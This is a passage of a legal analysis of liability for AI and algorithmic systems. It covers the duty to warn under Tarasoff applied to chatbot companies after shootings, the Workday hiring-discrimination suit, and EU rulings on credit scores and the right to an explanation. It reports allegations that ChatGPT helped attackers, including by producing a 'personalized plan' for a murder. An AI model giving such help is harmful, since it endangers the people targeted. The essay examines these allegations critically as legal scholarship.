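*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known exception. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police. They detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court reasoned in three steps:

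1. People ordinarily have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers.
2. An exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. Treating a patient creates one, so it did not matter that the therapist had no relationship with Tarasoff.
3. The duty arises when the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to a foreseeable victim. The therapist must then take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning her or the police.

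The court did not extend this duty to the campus police. They knew of the threat and had detained Poddar, but this did not create a duty because they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

California's legislature narrowed the *Tarasoff* rule in 1985 to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit them to, and four recognise neither a duty nor a permission. A Florida appeal court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991, but the state has since passed a law requiring psychiatrists to tell the police about certain specific threats.

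### Whether a chatbot company fits

The general rule protects people who merely fail to act. If the man in the bar had improved the stranger's plan, the rule would not protect him. Plaintiffs who allege that ChatGPT gave an attacker practical help, as in Florida and North Carolina, can argue that they do not need *Tarasoff* because OpenAI's own product added to the danger, so OpenAI owed the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They would still have to prove that the help made a difference. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025 is about a failure to act, so it probably does need an exception to the general rule.

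Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that the exception applies because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In its motion of 18 November 2026, OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true but settles little, because the 1985 statute exists to shield psychotherapists from most such suits, and falling outside it leaves OpenAI under the judge-made rules that *Tarasoff* applied.

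Those rules still give OpenAI a good argument. A therapist assesses patients face to face and can seek to have them confined. OpenAI can close an account, but Van Rootselaar opened another. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeal court that covers California held that a social network had no special relationship with a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met on it. That site only carried messages between its users, while ChatGPT writes its own replies and can keep up a conversation for months. A court could reasonably find that OpenAI had a special relationship with a user who confided in ChatGPT as she would in a therapist, but not with someone who used it to fix spreadsheets.

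A stronger moral argument is based on who could have prevented the harm. The students could do nothing about conversations they had never heard of, while OpenAI's staff had read some of them. But the campus police in *Tarasoff* were in a similar position, and the court did not hold them liable.

The requirement of a foreseeable victim is easier to meet in some cases than in others. A plan to murder a husband identifies its victim, while general talk of gun violence does not, and OpenAI stresses that a psychotherapist's duty concerns a "readily identifiable person". Identifying the victim matters a great deal if the duty is to warn that person, because warning an entire town is impractical. It matters less if the duty is to tell the police, who can find out whom a person might attack. Some courts outside California have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have wanted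 a closer link to a particular victim.

Another problem is whether a company knows about a danger that only its software has detected. Poddar's therapist heard the threat and understood it. The Tumbler Ridge case is similar, since the plaintiffs allege that two employees read the conversations and were alarmed. In other cases, perhaps only software processed the messages. Jonathan Gavalas killed himself in October 2025 after what his father's lawsuit calls a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If nobody read those flags, Google may not have known that he was in danger, but *Tarasoff* also covers what a therapist should have known.

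### OpenAI's defence in Florida

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the university shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The strength of the first point depends on Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Many harmless people, including new owners and crime novelists, ask how a pistol works. If Ikner asked nothing more revealing, it is hard to see what OpenAI should have noticed. If he went on to ask about people he wanted to hurt or where crowds gathered, the defence is much weaker. The second point applies the bystander rule again, so it does not answer the allegation that ChatGPT helped him.

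OpenAI is also relying on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it argues that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same protection as books and video games. The Florida widow told a federal court that the amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

American courts have usually rejected claims that a film or game inspired a killer, but they have made exceptions for practical instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession. Still, a "personalized plan" for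 murdering a particular man is closer to that manual than to a video game. Free speech is also an awkward defence to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police in June 2025, because that claim concerns something the company did not say.

### False alarms

The strongest practical objection to a duty to warn is that attackers are extremely rare among hundreds of millions of users, so even an accurate filter would mostly flag people who will never attack anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom will discuss an attack with it and carry it out within a year. A filter that flags 90 of those 100 and only one in 10,000 of the other users would still wrongly flag about 50,000 people.

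The company could report every flagged account, or have staff review them first. Suppose a loose review passes on 80% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the others, while a strict one passes on 40% and 0.1%:

| What the company reports | Attackers reported | Other users reported | Chance that a reported user is an attacker | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 90 | 50,000 | 0.18% | 10 |
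| Accounts that pass a loose review | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 28 |
| Accounts that pass a strict review | 36 | 50 | 42% | 64 |

Reporting every flag would be absurd, since more than 99.8% of the reports would concern people who were not going to attack anyone. The choice between loose and strict review is harder, because loose review catches 36 more attackers but also reports 950 more people who were no threat. One chance in 15 that someone is about to kill seems high enough to justify a phone call to the police, though not an armed raid. So the right threshold depends partly on how the police respond to a report, which the company does not control. A report may also fail to prevent an attack, as happened when the campus police released Poddar.

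Real reviewers may do much worse than these invented ones. Lior points out that even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and the moderators who read flagged conversations are not clinicians.

Lior's proposal avoids the worst of the problem by limiting the duty to cases in which a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the conversation, starting with the most serious and credible threats. If the allegation about the two employees is true, Tumbler Ridge meets that test, and the false-alarm objection is a weak defence for OpenAI in that case. But a company that owes a duty only after reviewing an account can avoid the duty by reviewing fewer accounts. Lior expects courts to reject that kind of wilful blindness. A law requiring a minimum level of review would be more reliable, but it would make companies read more private conversations.

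### Privacy and people reported by mistake

Lior thinks a duty to warn would be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists. *Tarasoff* requires therapists to break their professional obligation of confidentiality, whereas AI companies promise much less, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

That argument is only half convincing. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages whether or not the law protects what they write, and it would be odd to treat weak protection as a reason to weaken it further. Someone with violent thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might call the police, and so never see its suggestion to get help. Therapists had similar worries after *Tarasoff*. Lior also warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to conduct surveillance that officials then misuse, possibly in breach of the constitutional limits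 on searches.

The person reported by mistake also has a claim to an explanation. Suppose a 16-year-old writes a horror story with a chatbot's help, the company reports her, and two police officers come to her door. She has lost her account and may now be in a police database. The visit has also frightened her parents, who never used the chatbot. Once it is safe to tell her, the company should explain what it reported and why, and give her a way to have the record corrected. A duty to warn without those protections would help potential victims but harm people reported by mistake, who are equally unable to challenge the company's decisions.

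### What the Tumbler Ridge families have learned

Most of what the public first learned came from journalists. In September 2026 British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Premier David Eby blamed a new round of lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

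The plaintiffs have since obtained the complete logs, which the British Columbia authorities attached to their complaint. OpenAI then tried to keep even the quoted passages out of public view. It cited the ongoing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of electronic messages.

On 3 December 2026 the federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected all three grounds. No Canadian authority had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She allowed the parties to black out only guidance on making weapons and references to third parties, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December. The two sides must still negotiate over the full logs.

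Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That could matter to other families, because a company that can rely on the act has grounds to refuse them a dead relative's or an attacker's conversations. But other judges do not have to follow the finding.

She has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. OpenAI had earlier argued that British Columbia was the better place for the litigation. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under the province's wrongful death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs.

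The logs show what ChatGPT wrote but not why OpenAI decided against calling the police. Altman has written to the community that he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the banned account, but this apology does not explain the decision. The families need internal messages and sworn testimony to learn whether anyone overruled the reviewers, who did so and what reasons they gave. They will probably get that evidence only if their claims survive OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

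### When OpenAI now alerts the police

OpenAI changed its policy within weeks of the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said that mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases. It no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it makes a report. OpenAI said that under the new rules it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

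This is the closest OpenAI has come to admitting that its old threshold was wrong, but the families may not be able to use it to prove negligence. American courts generally do not allow later safety improvements as evidence of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. The reform also has a drawback for users. In the invented example, it would move OpenAI from strict review towards loose review, which would catch more attackers but also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

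In March, Solomon also asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the previous year and reconsider, under its new threshold, whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review would be worth more to potential victims than the apology, since some of the people OpenAI chose not to report under the old threshold may still be dangerous.

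## Job applicants screened by software: Mobley v. Workday

In the chatbot suits, someone other than the developer carried out the killings. Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, similarly argues that employers, not Workday, turned down the job applicants. Derek Mobley's suit is the leading American test of that argument.

### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software without being hired. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 am and received a rejection by 1:50 am.

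Each job advert led to a Workday page on the employer's site, where he had to open an account and submit his CV. So he used part of Workday's software, but he had no say in whether the software scored him, and he had to guess from the timing of the emails whether it had.

Each employer rejected Mobley as one applicant among many, and a single rejection proves nothing, but Workday was the one company common to all of them. According to the plaintiffs' figures, which BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) attributes to a Workday witness, there were more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. At that rate, 100 applications would bring seven or eight offers. Mobley's record is therefore unusual, although most people who apply for 100 jobs are people employers keep rejecting,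 for good reasons or bad.

Mobley complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in June 2021. It dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). The first version of the suit failed in January 2024, when the court held that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, one of the kinds of business that discrimination law covers, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. He tried again a month later, arguing among other things that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC had not sued any employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), but it filed a brief supporting him.

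### Workday as the employers' agent

The three federal statutes that Mobley now relies on forbid employers to discriminate by race, age or disability, among other grounds, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent when employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

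Workday relied on an earlier ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin thought the reasons for that rule did not apply to Workday. The rule protects people with limited means whose employer already controls them closely. Workday is not short of money and, on Mobley's account, its customers do not control it closely.

Lin also considered it irrelevant that software did the work. She cited a pensions administrator that an appeal court had held liable for using mortality tables that favoured men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

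She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject every graduate of a historically Black college and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would succeed only if they knew. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

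Under the ruling, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable.

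### Disparate impact

The surviving claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another without a good enough reason. Nobody has to have meant it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for an office job and a tool rates how well their skills match it:

| Age | Applicants | Rated "strong" or "good" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 240 | 40% |
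| 40 and over | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The older applicants' rate is 62.5% of the younger ones'. Federal guidelines treat anything below 80% as a warning sign, although they cover race and sex, not age. If the older applicants had done as well as the younger ones, the tool would have recommended 160 of them. The tool could produce this result without any data on age. If it learned from the employer's current staff, most of whom graduated recently, it might favour recent degrees. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools learn from existing workforces in this way, and Workday denies it.

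A plaintiff has to show that the gap exists and that a specific practice caused it. In a race case, the defendant can still win if the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. In an age case, the practice only has to be based on a reasonable factor other than age. A tool that favours recent training in a fast-changing field might therefore be lawful even if it rejects older applicants more often.

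A gap in recommendation rates between age groups can also be misleading. Suppose one employer's tool recommends half of all applicants and another's recommends a tenth, regardless of age. Of 1,000 younger people, 800 apply to the first employer and 200 to the second, while 200 of 1,000 older people apply to the first and 800 to the second. The tools recommend 420 younger applicants and only 180 older ones, though neither treats the age groups differently. To rule this out, plaintiffs need to know who applied where, how old they were and how the software rated them.

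### Proving it without the model

At the start of the case, Mobley needed only facts that made his claim plausible. Lin accepted the number and range of his rejections, his experience in similar jobs, and the rejection email sent at 1:50 am, which suggested that no person had read his application. Mobley also cited research on biased hiring software, including a tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women. An applicant who keeps her rejection emails could gather much of this evidence without seeing the model.

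The plaintiffs need statistics for later stages of the case and have struggled to get them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She allowed Workday to withhold the results of its bias tests because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to hand over data on its customers' applicants, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it controlled that data. Beeler did order it to produce official reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

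In July the court added that Workday does not possess the applicant data, which sits in separate customer accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers, but some employers have told them to ask Workday.

Beeler's rulings may well be correct under ordinary rules of evidence, but Workday can say publicly that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people its software rated. Cofone and Strandburg would have companies publish error rates by group first.

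The plaintiffs' lawyers made matters worse. Workday gave them a customer list in October 2025, but by January they had sent no subpoenas. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

### Notifying older applicants

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin had allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 without getting a recommendation. To belong to this group, a person must meet three conditions:

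1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or the software rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might have to be notified. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave its possible victims uninformed. She also held that applicants who ask the court to stop the practice need not show that they would have got a job, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still matter if they seek damages.

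Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. Under the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan*, they began by listing, in an online form, each employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. The list was needed because only applications to employers that had switched on the AI features could count. Compiling it is a lot to ask of someone who has sent hundreds of applications over five years. More than 15,000 people have joined, a tiny fraction of the number Workday warned about.

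### Who made the decision

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which would automatically include everyone affected. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Judge Lin to break up the group of older applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both of Workday's filings.

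Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Each customer chooses which features to use and how to set them up, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. This is a good defense against applicants whom an employer ruled out by its own criteria, and Lin has already excluded them from the group. It is weaker when the vendor's model produces the rating. Suppose a recruiter receives 800 applications, has time to read 50 and starts with the highest rated. She never decides to reject the 51st applicant, but the rating has ended that person's chances. Lin has also ruled that Mobley's claim rests on Workday's AI taking part in the decision, which it can do without rejecting anyone automatically.

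Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 at all. Someone the software never scored has no claim against Workday, but only Workday and its customers could show who was scored. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a substitute, as another court had allowed in a case against Google.

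Workday's best factual point is that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If the AI were shutting them out, one would expect some difference. But the comparison is crude, because the employers and jobs differ and most applications fail anyway. In the office job example, 60% of the younger applicants also did not get a good rating, so a real gap could be hard to see in a list of rejections.

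The age claims also depend on an unsettled legal question. In March 2026 Lin again held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's argument against this "sketchy". But two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument, so a higher court could still agree with Workday. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

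California law may give the plaintiffs another basis for their claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin let claims under the state's discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday would be responsible for its own conduct, whether or not an employer is also liable.

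No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually, and few could afford to do that over one job they didn't get.

### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a report

Mobley has to prove discrimination, but the applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, are suing under consumer-reporting law, which does not require that proof. They allege that Eightfold's software generates profiles and scores of job applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The laws they rely on include the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal statute that also governs background checks on job applicants.

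The act applies if Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, meaning roughly a business that assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports on them to others. A report counts if it bears on matters such as someone's character or personal characteristics and an employer uses it in deciding whether to hire them. If a score meets that test, the applicant gains these rights:

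1. Before getting the report, the employer must tell her in a separate written document that it may obtain one, and she must agree in writing.
2. Before rejecting her even partly because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights.
3. After rejecting her, the employer must tell her so and name the agency. It must also tell her that she can get a free copy of her file within 60 days and dispute errors.
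4. If she disputes something, the agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or impossible to verify.

The second step should give the applicant time to respond, so an employer following it could hardly have rejected Mobley within an hour based on a score. It would also tell each applicant whether software had scored her, which Workday says most of the 15,000 cannot show. If the company wilfully breaks the rules, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss.

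These rights help applicants correct facts more than judgements. An applicant can show that she has a degree her profile omits, but it is much harder to show that a prediction of her performance is inaccurate. The agency does not have to include risk scores or predictors when she asks for her file, so she may be able to see them only in the employer's copy of the report. The employer's notice must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The act does not require the employer to keep the job open while the agency investigates.

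A vendor can reply that it supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants, and does not compile reports. Contracts like Workday's, under which the employer owns the data, would support that argument, but it would be much less convincing if the vendor added information from elsewhere. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned employers in 2024 that the act could cover algorithmic scores from outside companies, but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

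### State and city rules

Federal regulators have also retreated on discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still use it, and several states have added rules of their own:

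| Place | What the rule does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Requires a yearly independent bias audit and advance notice to candidates | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| California, civil rights rules | Apply discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the records for four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | Bars AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and requires notice of its use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
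| Colorado | Requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to Mills | Signed 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 law |
| Connecticut | Stops employers using AI as a defence to discrimination claims | In force since 1 October 2026, with fuller notice duties a year later |
| California, privacy rules | Give applicants to larger businesses notice and an explanation on request when software makes the decision | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

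New York City's law has the longest record, and that record is poor. Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" over the law's first two years. Officials had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of unlawful use could cost an employer up to $44,000, none of which would go to the rejected applicant.

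Even perfect compliance would not have helped Mobley much with his age claim, because the city's audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers initially decide for themselves whether a tool does.

California's privacy rules have a similar gap. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't cover a decision if the recruiter understands the score, considers the rest of the application and has the power to overrule the software. The applicant may still have lost the job because of a low score, but those rules give her no right to learn about it.

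## People scored by credit agencies: the SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet rulings

Workday argues that employers reject applicants and that it only supplies the software. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, made a similar argument about its scores, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to list the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that the companies buying its scores made the decisions.

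To estimate how likely someone is to repay, SCHUFA groups her with people who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. Its customers are the companies that receive the scores.

### Why a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally bans decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. OQ's case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret it, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The court went through three conditions:

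1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision has to be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was.
3. The decision has to affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The German court handling the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

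Calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise the bank would have to explain its decision to people like OQ but generally would not know how the agency had reached the score, while the agency would know but would not have to explain it.

The court did not define "strongly". Suppose Bank A refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores without looking further, while loan officers at Bank B read the same applicants' bank statements and approve 45 of them. The score is almost certainly an automated decision when it goes to Bank A, and probably not when it goes to Bank B. An agency's duties therefore depend on what its customers do with the score. Since the agency may not know this, its safest course is to have an explanation ready for everyone it scores.

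The ruling applies to a developer that runs its own model on people's data, as SCHUFA did. It probably does not apply to a firm that sells scoring software to a bank and never handles the applicants' data. The GDPR puts these duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and in that case the bank would be the controller.

The CJEU left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Automated decisions are banned unless an exception applies, and the only German law that might have provided one regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. If that law does not provide a valid exception, SCHUFA has been breaking the ban.

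### Who owes what under EU law

Three provisions matter most to someone with a bad score. Two are in the GDPR, and the third is in the AI Act:

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | Anyone whose personal data it uses | A copy of the data on request and, for a solely automated decision, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences | Trade secrets and other people's rights can limit the answer |
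| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller that makes a solely automated decision | The person it significantly affects | Not to make the decision unless an exception applies, and then to offer safeguards | The decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system | A person significantly affected by a decision that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure, exceptions in EU or national law, and cases where EU law already gives her the right |

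The safeguards under Article 22 include at least human review, a chance for the person to give her view, and a way to contest the decision. Controllers must also meet stricter conditions before using sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in an automated decision.

Article 15 helps only people who ask. A separate article requires companies that get personal data from sources other than the people themselves, as credit agencies do, to tell those people about automated decisions without being asked. People who have never heard of the agency may still miss the notice.

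### What counts as an explanation

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

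An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert wanted CK to receive these items:

- her data
- the formula
- the value she had been given for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value
- other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation

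The CJEU held that the agency must explain to CK, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used. The agency must do this even if the calculation is complicated. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a score like CK's, the national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

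The rule exists because Article 22 lets people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons. The agency also has to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score it sent her.

### An explanation that fails and one that passes

Take the student who could not get a phone contract because a credit agency's model rated her as likely to default. Suppose the agency answers her request like this:

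> Your score is 44. We calculated it with a recognised statistical method, using address, account and payment data. Our weightings are trade secrets. The phone company made the decision, so please contact it with any questions.

This should fail. She learns which kinds of data the agency used but not what it held about her, what counted against her or what would have changed the result. Adding the formula would not help. This answer would be much better:

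> Your score is 44 out of 100, and the phone company refuses applicants below 55. We estimate how likely you are to pay your bills by comparing your record with other people's. Everyone starts with 70 points. You lost 15 for an unpaid electricity bill of €85 recorded in March 2026, 9 for having three addresses in two years, and 6 for having no bank account older than a year, and you gained 4 for having no court judgments for debt. Without the unpaid bill you would have scored 59 and passed. Neither fewer moves nor an older account would have been enough alone. If any of this is wrong or unfair, you can reply to this letter, and a member of staff with the power to change your score will review it.

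This letter would probably be a sufficient explanation, although national courts decide each case. If the bill belonged to the previous tenant, the student now knows what to dispute and that winning would get her the phone. The letter is accurate only if the model simply adds and subtracts points. If the model is more complicated, the points are only an approximation, and an agency that presents them as its real method might not be describing the procedure "actually applied". The agency could still run the model again without the bill to find out what her score would have been.

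Even the better letter gives her no justification, such as why moving house should count against anyone. She can ask the reviewer for one, but the GDPR does not clearly require the agency to provide it.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it owed CK nothing more. An Austrian law supported that argument by generally ruling out access when disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can justify withholding some of the information, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any.

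The court's preference for short explanations makes the conflict smaller. A competitor that collected a few hundred letters like the student's could work out many of the agency's point values. The agency could reduce this risk by leaving out the points and telling the student that the unpaid bill mattered most and that she would have passed without it. She would lose little, because the exact formula is nearly useless to her.

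The same procedure covers other people's data. The expert in CK's case wanted her to see other people's scores so that she could check the agency's account, but this would have exposed their information. A judge can examine the scores instead. This check matters because an explanation can be clear but false, and the person who receives it usually cannot tell.

The company still decides first what is secret, and the person has to dispute that decision without knowing what the company left out.

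### How the agencies answered

Both women got an answer, but neither answer was much use. Challenging them took years:

| | OQ and SCHUFA | CK and Dun & Bradstreet |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Score and broad outline of the method | A favourable score and a claim of "equal weighting" |
| Early official response | Authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, 20 months after she made it | Authority ordered disclosure, and a court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law |
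| Next step | She appealed to a court, which referred the case to the CJEU | Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, although the agency had added nothing |
| CJEU ruling | December 2023 | February 2025 |

Two lawsuits cannot show how common bad answers are, because people who get a good answer seldom sue. But CK's case, which began over a €10 phone contract, shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. Even with a final ruling in her favour, she needed more than five years and a judgment from the EU's highest court to establish what the agency had to tell her.

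SCHUFA also told the CJEU that it had provided enough information and had already erased the disputed score. Erasing a score may help someone applying for another loan, but it doesn't explain why their last application was refused.

The GDPR allows people to claim compensation for damage that a breach causes, including distress. This gives the student a claim that the Product Liability Directive does not, but she would have to prove the damage, and a lawyer would probably cost more than she could win.

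### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply if a loan officer seriously considers the score along with other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to help in such cases. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even when a human is involved. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use. The lawyer Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes Article 86 as the only right the act gives to affected people.

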